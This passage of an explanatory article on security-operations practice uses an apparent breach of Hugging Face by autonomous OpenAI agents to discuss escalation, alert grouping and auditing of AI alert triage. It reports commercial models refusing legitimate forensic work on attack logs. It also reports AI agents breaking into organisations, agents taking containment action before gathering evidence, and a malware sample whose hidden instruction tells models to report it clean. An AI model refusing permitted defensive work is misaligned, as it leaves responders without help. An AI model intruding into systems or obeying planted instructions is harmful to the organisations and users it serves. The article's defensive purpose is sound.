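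According to noze, several monitoring tools, including the SIEM, produced signals. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that security controls blocked many of the agent's attempts over several days, but nobody followed these up. The accounts disagree about whether the signals were linked. Both Kaspersky and *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, from Tech Trenches, report that the software linked them but that the result never got the attention of the people on call. noze reports that the signals were never linked and that nothing raised the severity of the separate alerts.

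Either way, the software had evidence of an attack and no person acted on it in time, so the clearest failure was in escalation. The company addressed this by changing its detection and alerting so that a severe signal now pages a responder within minutes, on any day of the week.

It is unclear how many hours escalation took, because neither the disclosure nor the summaries by noze and Kaspersky say when the software first linked the signals or when a person first read the result. If the software linked them at noon on Saturday, nearly all the delay was in escalation, but if it did so early on Monday, much of the delay was in detection. The response was probably fairly quick. On Thursday 16 July the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday, the day it cut the agent off. Tech Trenches dates the containment to 16 July, but that was the day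 of the announcement.

The case also doesn't prove that AI triage catches new kinds of attack. The attacker was new in that no human was directing it, but Kaspersky found nothing novel in its techniques. Hugging Face may have been more alert than most. Tech Trenches reports that when Anthropic checked its own test runs, it found that its models had broken into three organisations, two of which had not noticed.

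In the Hugging Face breach, the agent took 13 hours to gain administrator rights, according to Kaspersky, so a person paged in the first hour would have had half a day to stop it. That timing supports asking less of defenders than the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) did when it concluded that they must work at machine speed, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) argues that the phrase describes only a very small subset of attacks. Kaspersky also points out that some ransomware gangs take over a network within hours without AI, so a SOC that can wake the right person on a Saturday is better prepared for them too.

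### When commercial models refuse the evidence

Once the agent was out, responders had to work out what it had done. Hugging Face counts 17,613 actions in its interactive replay of the attack. At one minute per action, one person would need 294 hours to read them all, or about 37 eight-hour shifts. The company instead had language-model agents analyse the log, and it says this took hours instead of the usual days. That comparison is the company's own estimate, and it does not explain in its disclosure how anyone checked the result.

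The first attempt failed because responders had to submit large amounts of real attack material, and the commercial models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini reports that the models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, "refused a large part of that work". The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

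A SOC could easily miss this problem in an ordinary test. Fable 5 rarely refused in the Boss of the SOC contest, but contest questions contain far less live attack material than a real investigation. A better test is to give the model the commands and files from one of the SOC's own past incidents and count how often it refuses.

If the model does refuse, a SOC has two main options, and both take preparation. The first is to join a programme that gives vetted defenders access with fewer restrictions, which Anthropic and OpenAI each run. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's after the attack, according to Help Net Security, but a SOC should apply before it needs access. The second is to run a model on its own hardware. Hugging Face could set one up during an incident because hosting models is its business, but few other companies could. Tech Trenches warns against a model that only one engineer can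 reach from one laptop, since the breach may come at three in the morning. A small SOC may do better to hire an incident-response firm that already runs such a model, and ask for a demonstration.

The test should also check accuracy. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed passwords, keys and other secrets. Responders found the rest after decoding the agent's traffic. A team that replaced only the credentials from the first scan would have left the other three-quarters usable. Hugging Face reduced that risk because it also began replacing credentials more widely as a precaution.

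Attack material may also contain prompt injection. Tech Trenches describes a malware sample from 2025 with a hidden instruction to report the file as clean. The security firm Check Point tried two models on the sample, and neither followed the instruction. Other models might, so it makes sense to include a similar instruction in the test material.

### Group the alerts into one case

Software can group alerts that share an account, a machine, an access key or a destination. In *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？* ("Why didn't 17,000 actions wake the engineer on call?"), knightmare (2026) imagines that engineer with four systems open, each showing one small oddity. knightmare recommends that engineers attach a shared identifier to every record of the same task, so that a search in one system leads to the matching records in the others. This works well for a company's own software, but an intruder who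 keeps changing accounts and machines leaves no such identifier. The SOC then has to link the records of the intrusion by whatever they still have in common.

An analyst needs a single case with a timeline, the systems affected and the few events that matter most, because small groups of similar actions can still be too numerous to read. Hugging Face's investigators sorted 17,613 actions into about 6,280 clusters, averaging fewer than three actions each. Even at a minute per cluster, reading them all would take about 105 hours. Elastic Security Labs' *Speeding APT Attack Confirmation with Attack Discovery, Workflows, and Agent Builder* demonstrates the single-case approach with the company's own product, which combined five critical alerts out of more than 30 into one case and added the analyst on call to a chat about it. This vendor example includes no error rates, and its hourly grouping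 could add up to an hour's delay.

Grouping also makes a mistake more serious. If an analyst closes a case of 60 alerts because a planned change explains 58 of them, she also closes the two it doesn't explain. The software should therefore keep every alert visible within the case and let her close only those the change explains.

### Decide who gets woken, and for what

A rule that pages someone for every severe alert will miss an attack if the software rates each piece of it as minor, so the severity of the whole case has to rise as the pieces add up. Kaspersky recommends raising the priority automatically when the number of blocked attempts jumps, and investigating errors that far exceed their usual rate. Its example is hundreds of failed logins within ten minutes across four systems.

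Such a rule will sometimes wake people for false alarms. If it checks once an hour and 1% of checks raise a false alarm, it will cause about 88 false pages a year, or one every four days, and staff will learn to assume that pages are false. At 0.1%, there would be about nine a year. Requiring signals from two unrelated tools should help, as should checking the change calendar first, so that a merger doesn't wake anyone. A planned change should lower the urgency only of the alerts it would produce, since an attack can happen on the same weekend.

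The rota should name a second person to call if the first doesn't answer within, say, ten minutes. It should also list which kinds of system each person can assess, because a colleague who has never worked with the cloud servers will be little help with an attack on them. For each specialism that only one person has, the SOC needs an outside contact or a second person in training.

A red team can test these preparations by staging an attack on a Saturday night without warning the people on call. Someone should record when the first signal appeared, when the software grouped the alerts, when it paged a person, when that person replied and when the affected system went offline. These times make it possible to separate delays in detection, escalation and response, which cannot be done from the public accounts of the Hugging Face attack.

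### Give someone on shift the authority to disconnect systems

An analyst who answers within minutes can still lose hours looking for a manager to approve a shutdown. On the Saturday of the attack, the agent averaged about 320 recorded actions an hour. The CSA advises companies to confirm now that their teams can shut down risky activity, according to TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*.

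A SOC can settle most of this in advance if its list of systems that need approval for a shutdown also names the systems that the person on call may disconnect without approval. Suppose a night without one internal system would cost $20,000, and the evidence suggests a 10% chance of a real intrusion. Disconnecting the system is worthwhile if it would prevent more than $200,000 of damage in a real intrusion. Managers can agree on such figures beforehand more easily than an analyst can estimate them alone at night.

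The analyst also doesn't need to know who the intruder is. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July for help revoking credentials that OpenAI's agents had obtained, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

Handing the whole decision to software is riskier. Tech Trenches describes OpenSec, a February 2026 test in which language-model agents responded to incidents while facing prompt injection. GPT-5.2 took containment action in every episode, usually before gathering evidence, and had a false-positive rate of 82.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted in 62.5% of episodes, with a false-positive rate of 45%. Newer models may show more restraint, but a SOC should test that before letting one disconnect servers. Until then, the software could take smaller steps, such as slowing or temporarily blocking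 a single account, while the person on call decides whether to do more.

### Plan for the second night

Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists and thanked its own teams for responding "around the clock", but the disclosure does not say how many of its staff responded or how long they worked. A SOC can estimate its own needs. Suppose a response lasts 72 hours and always requires two people who can judge the evidence, for a total of 144 hours of skilled work. If each person works three 12-hour shifts, the SOC needs four such people. A team with only two will have exhausted staff making its most important decisions on the second night, unless it has already arranged for help.

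Extra analysts can clear the backlog much faster if they can do the work. In the earlier example, two analysts needed 100 hours to clear 60 new cases alongside their usual ones. Two more analysts working only on the new cases would cut that to about 17 hours. The person leading the response should hand over at a fixed hour and go home, leaving a written timeline so that the relief team doesn't have to keep phoning her.

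Ordinary alerts keep coming during an incident. Kaspersky warns that the noise from an agent's failed attempts can hide the actions that matter, so a SOC can't safely ignore the rest of its queue while it handles the main case. Managers can decide beforehand which kinds of alerts can wait three days, and keep one analyst on the others.

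## Check what was closed and feed the results back

If the software closes an attack as harmless, the SOC may not learn of it until months later, from a customer or a ransom note. False pages are noticed sooner because the people they wake at night complain the next morning.

### Why missed attacks stay out of sight

Suppose software receives 4,000 alerts a day, four of them from real attacks. It closes 3,600 and escalates 400, and analysts agree with its verdict on 95% of the 400. That agreement rate would be the same whether the closed alerts included no attacks or three, because analysts never reviewed them.

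The share of closures that are correct is not much better as a measure. Tsegai and colleagues report that AIDA closed 1,017 alerts on ALERT-BENCH, where it was known which alerts were attacks, and that 99.3% of those closed were harmless. The other seven were attack alerts. A manager who opened 100 of the closures at random would have found none of the seven almost half the time. When attacks are as rare among alerts as they ordinarily are, the share would be close to 100% even if the software missed every attack.

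### What a random sample can show

If a share *m* of closures are missed attacks, the chance that *n* randomly chosen closures include none of them is (1 − *m*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*mn*). This drops to 5% when *mn* is about 3, which gives the 3/*n* rule. The table applies this rule to 3,600 closures a day.

| Closures checked, with no misses found | Highest miss rate still plausible | Misses a day this allows | Hours of checking |
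|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 36 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3.6 | 250 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.36 | 2,500 |

The hours are based on an assumed five minutes per closure, the pace in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, where 12 analysts had half an hour for six real alerts.

Finding no attacks in a sample of 300 closed alerts is almost no evidence that the software is catching attacks. Only one alert in 1,000 is an attack, so software that closed all 4,000 alerts would still pass this audit 74% of the time. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reports a base rate of 0.01%, at which the same software would pass 97% of the time. The SOC in that paper received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, so about 2 to 13 a day were real attacks.

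Samples that do contain misses can mislead too. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) considers a random sample that contains one error on average. Such a sample contains none about 37% of the time and two or more about 26% of the time. The SOC would therefore report a miss rate of zero or at least twice the true rate in almost two out of three audits.

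The auditors also make mistakes. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that investigate security incidents, estimates that Tier 2 analysts recognise 85% to 90% of real attacks and correctly reject 70% to 80% of false alarms. Allowing for the missed attacks raises the audit's 1% bound only slightly, to about 1.2%. The false alarms create more work, because analysts would mistake 60 to 90 of 300 harmless closures for attacks, and someone would have to review each one again. The real number may be lower, since most closures are probably easier to judge than the alerts that reach Tier 2.

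### Sample where misses are likelier

Analysts find more missed attacks in the same time if they start with doubtful closures, such as those with low p-values or those where the agent's searches returned nothing. On ALERT-BENCH, across the five approaches that Tsegai and colleagues compared with AIDA, 18% of the closures that followed empty searches were missed attacks, versus 9% of the other closures.

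Disagreement between approaches was a stronger sign of a missed attack. Direct-Prompt, the best of the five, closed 1,112 alerts, of which 207 were escalated by at least one of the other four. Those 207 alerts, 19% of the closures, included 65 of the 91 attacks it missed (71%).

If the same signal worked at the company with 3,600 closures, it would mark about 500 of them. Suppose the software misses one attack a day and analysts check 50 closures a day. They would find a missed attack about every 14 days if they chose from the marked closures, compared with about every 72 days if they chose at random. But to get the signal, the SOC has to run four more investigations on every closed alert. The estimate also relies on a ratio from one recorded network where nearly all the attack alerts were scans.

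A sample of doubtful closures exaggerates the overall miss rate unless the SOC corrects for how it chose them. The usual correction, importance weighting, counts each miss as 1 divided by its chance of selection. If analysts check 40 of the 500 marked closures and 10 of the other 3,100, a miss in the first group counts as 12.5 and a miss in the second as 310. The estimate is right on average, but one miss found among the unmarked closures would raise it sharply. In *Needle in a Haystack*, Marchant (2020) developed a method that changes the selection as labels arrive, to make the estimate as precise as possible. It is meant for problems where the rare class may be one item in a million, such as matching database records, and a SOC would need to test it on alerts before relying on it.

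Weighted sampling rarely selects an attack that looks ordinary by every measure, which is a good reason to keep checking a few closures at random. In ALERT-BENCH, all five approaches closed the same 26 attack alerts, so disagreement among them would not have flagged those alerts.

### Plant attacks with known answers

*SAIBERSOC* describes a tool that tests a working SOC with synthetic attacks. The tool holds recorded network traffic for each stage of an attack, such as scanning a network or exploiting a known flaw. It combines several stages, changes the addresses to fit the SOC's network and replays the traffic into the sensors at a time the analysts don't know. Because the tool built the attack, it can check the analysts' report against the right answer.

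In the experiment, 124 students acted as analysts on the real monitoring system of a university department. The attacks were based on Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices, and on a flaw in the Exim mail server. The method distinguished a good configuration of the security operations center (SOC) from a bad one and found no difference where none should exist. But the participants were students, and both attacks were already well known.

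A SOC can measure recall directly by planting attacks, which takes far fewer samples than a random audit. If the software escalates all of 60 planted attacks, it probably misses no more than 5% of similar attacks. At four real attacks a day, it would miss at most one every five days on average. A random audit would have to check about 54,000 closures and find no missed attacks to support the same claim.

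The result applies only to attacks that resemble the planted ones, so the team would learn little about how the software handles stolen credentials from 60 copies of the same port scan. The team should keep planted alerts out of the training data, or the software may learn to recognise the tests. Someone on duty has to know about each test so that an analyst doesn't disconnect a server because of it.

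### Hunt in the logs and hide the first verdict

Threat hunting in the raw logs can uncover attacks that never triggered an alert, which an audit of closed alerts can't do. But it doesn't produce a miss rate, and analysts who find nothing may have looked in the wrong place.

A hunt takes less work when it starts from someone else's discovery. When CrowdStrike reported malicious activity from the 3CX app on 29 March 2023, a SOC could have searched the alerts it had closed in the previous week for any about the app. That search would have found alerts its analysts had dismissed, but not any that a new exception had suppressed.

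In a blind second reading, another analyst reviews a case without seeing the first verdict. Hiding the verdict matters because analysts in Microsoft's trial missed far more attacks when they saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict. A second reader can catch a mistake made in haste, but both readers will miss an attack if the evidence they need isn't in the logs. Neither reader would have had much reason to question the 3CX intruders' first login, which used a valid password.

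### How errors return with the feedback

Analysts' decisions can go back into the system as labels for a classifier, new rules or revised instructions for an agent. Some of those decisions are wrong, and analysts often disagree. In the study of 12 analysts, three dismissed an alert about a machine contacting an attacker's server. Two analysts picked at random from the 12 would have given opposite verdicts on the same alert about 22% of the time, excluding unanswered cases. The answer key was also inconsistent about one alert. The table of cases lists it as a trivial false positive, but a footnote calls it a true alarm because the machine involved should never have produced that traffic.

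A SOC should have two people label some cases independently and settle their differences before using the labels. A high score against past decisions can hide errors in those decisions. In one task from *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with company data, GPT-6 Astra had to identify couriers who stole orders. It treated the company's earlier decisions as true labels, as its instructions recommended, and built a model with an AUC of 0.932 against them, meaning the model ranked a courier labelled a thief above one labelled honest 93% of the time. But only one of the two labels was reliable, so the score partly measured how well the model copied old mistakes. SOC records have a similar weakness, since a confirmed attack is usually real but a closed alert may never have been properly investigated.

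*Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) describes a simple feedback loop. Analysts add or correct labels in a shared collection, and each day the system tests its classifier on the whole collection. If average accuracy across the classes falls below 90%, the system trains new models and deploys them. After retraining, the daily test includes the events the models were trained on, so it will probably overstate their accuracy. An attack that the classifier closed lowers the score only if someone finds it and corrects the label.

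Testing a new detector against the old one before switching is safer. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) does this with about 32 newly labelled network connections each time the system confirms drift. In a controlled test, automatic replacement did harm on average, but adding the check produced an average benefit. Randomly reversing up to 40% of the labels did not make the check harmful, but an attacker who chose which labels to corrupt might do more damage. At five minutes per connection, the labelling takes under three hours. However, the check needs a balanced set of attacks and harmless connections, and the study didn't count the work of finding them. If one connection in 1,000 is an attack, analysts choosing at random would have to look at about 16,000 connections to find 16 attacks.

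### When the system learns only from what it escalated

Analysts label only the alerts that reach them, so a classifier that learns only from their decisions is never corrected when it confidently closes an alert about a real attack. McFadden and colleagues tested a version of this problem with their Android malware network, which can reject an app instead of classifying it. On the newer apps, the network rejected about eight a month, and its average F1 was 62.5 out of 100 when it retrained on those alone. When the researchers added other uncertain apps, for a total of 50 labels a month, F1 rose to 70.8, although the network rejected about as many apps as before. On the older apps, the same change raised F1 from 59.2 to 68.2.

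The extra apps increased both the number and variety of labels, so the test can't show which mattered more. They were also apps the network had classified with low confidence, so they didn't include the mistakes it made with high confidence. A SOC can get labels for those mistakes from its random checks of closed alerts.

Exclusions are harder still to correct. Once an analyst excludes a program from a rule, the rule stops raising alerts for that program, so there are no closed alerts to check. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that this is why exclusions last so long, since people usually review a rule when it fires. Of the exclusions that maintainers did remove, 76% were removed within a year.

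They also offer a way to decide which exclusions to review first, based on what an attacker would have to do to qualify for one. In the exclusions they studied, 64.1% of the file-path entries would cover a program without special rights if it used the right filename. The best place to start is the 12.3% that are both broad and open to any user. The 18.4% that name one file in a protected folder can usually stay. A SOC could also record excluded matches without raising alerts, then check a few each week.

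Ndichu and colleagues found that the field still lacks a formal, auditable way to feed outcomes back without increasing alert suppression or creating blind spots that attackers can exploit. Until one exists, a SOC can at least log which cases led to each change, who approved it and what test it passed, so that someone can undo it.

### REFINE and changing criteria

Correct labels can also go out of date. For example, analysts may once have escalated every alert about a certain malicious address, but can safely close them now that the firewall blocks it. REFINE, the system that Chen and colleagues tested in a large company's SOC, rewrites an agent's triage instructions to keep up with such changes.

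A language model reads 100 past alerts with the analysts' decisions and writes instructions for the agent. The agent applies the instructions to five alerts at a time, and a model revises them after reviewing the agent's mistakes, giving priority to missed attacks. The finished instructions are short enough for an analyst to read and correct.

On later alerts, REFINE missed attacks in only one of the four categories, suspicious processes. It caught 81% of the attacks in that category, compared with 49% for GEPA and 58% for ACE, two other methods for improving an agent's instructions.

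REFINE's rule against missing any past attack also left people with more work. For alerts about stolen password hashes, its accuracy was 91% on the alerts it learned from but only 54% on later ones. ACE reached 82% on the later alerts but missed 8% of the attacks. All of REFINE's errors were harmless alerts that it escalated, mostly because of unfamiliar software. About 88% of the later harmless alerts came from programs absent from the earlier set, including new security tools. REFINE recognised 87.5% of the familiar programs as harmless, but 47.4% of the unfamiliar ones.

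Chen and colleagues designed REFINE to start again with recent alerts when accuracy drops significantly or when a sampled check finds an attack among the closures. They describe this updating but did not measure it. Like any random audit, the sampled check could easily overlook rare errors. At the error rates for suspicious processes, and with one attack in 1,000 alerts, about one closure in 3,900 would be a missed attack, and a sample of 300 closures would reveal one only 7% of the time.

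If overworked analysts start closing alerts carelessly, repeated updates will make careless closures REFINE's current standard. Recent records will also include the agent's own closures, which a SOC should leave out of the next update unless an analyst has checked them.

### Getting more from each label

*DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024) is designed to reduce the number of labels a malware classifier needs when a new family appears. Analysts normally supply only the family name, but with DREAM they can also correct the system's account of what the program does, such as stealing private data or controlling the phone remotely. The system then uses this feedback to update both the classifier and the drift detector.

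In one of the six combinations of dataset and classifier that He and colleagues tested, DREAM reached 90% accuracy with 20 labelled samples, while ordinary retraining needed 100. DREAM passed 90% in three of the six with 100 labels or fewer. Where it helped least, its F1 with 100 labels was 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary retraining. In the one setting where they tested wrong labels, DREAM was 96% accurate with 10% of 50 labels wrong, compared with 77% for ordinary retraining.

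How much working time DREAM saves is less clear. The descriptions of behaviour came from published threat reports on each family, and He and colleagues did not time analysts writing them. If describing a sample's behaviour takes five times as long as naming its family, 20 detailed labels take as long as 100 simple ones. The test used Android malware families, which are quite different from SOC alerts.

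Choosing carefully which samples to label can help without asking for more detail. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026), most selection methods kept detectors nearly as accurate with 10% of new samples labeled as with all of them labeled. That saves a malware laboratory a lot of labeling, but 10% of 3,600 daily closures is still 360 labels, or 30 hours of work a day.

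### The hours come from the same analysts

This table estimates the yearly cost of a modest programme. The amounts of work are assumptions that a SOC should replace with its own.

| Task | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Check 12 closures a day, at 5 minutes each | 365 |
| Look again at three flagged closures a day, at 10 minutes each | 183 |
| Prepare and investigate 60 planted attacks, at 3 hours each | 180 |
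| Hunt for threats 4 hours a week | 208 |
| Give five escalated cases a week a blind second reading, at 40 minutes each | 173 |
| Label 32 connections a month to test a new detector, at 5 minutes each | 32 |
| Total | 1,141 |

The checks would take about two-thirds of one analyst's working year, or just over three hours a day. The ten-person SOC that received 34 hours of cases a day from AIDA had about 38 analyst hours a day to handle them. If the checks joined the same queue, utilisation would rise from 88% to about 97%, and the mean wait for a case would grow from under two and a half hours to more than nine.

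Analysts could instead do the checks when the queue is empty, which would barely affect the wait. But the checks would then stop in busy weeks, when tired people and hurried rule changes are most likely to cause mistakes. A manager who wants the checks done every week has to set aside paid hours for them and subtract those hours from any the automation saves.

Even a year of these checks would leave the miss rate uncertain. If all 4,380 closures checked were a random sample and none was an attack, the software could still be missing two or three attacks a day. If analysts instead chose the 12 closures a day from the marked ones, and the software missed one attack a day, they would find about six misses a year. Each miss would be a real example of how the software fails, and analysts could search the other closures for the same mistake. A SOC that doesn't have time for the whole programme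 should probably start with the planted attacks, which take 180 hours a year and measure recall, and use any remaining time to check the marked closures.
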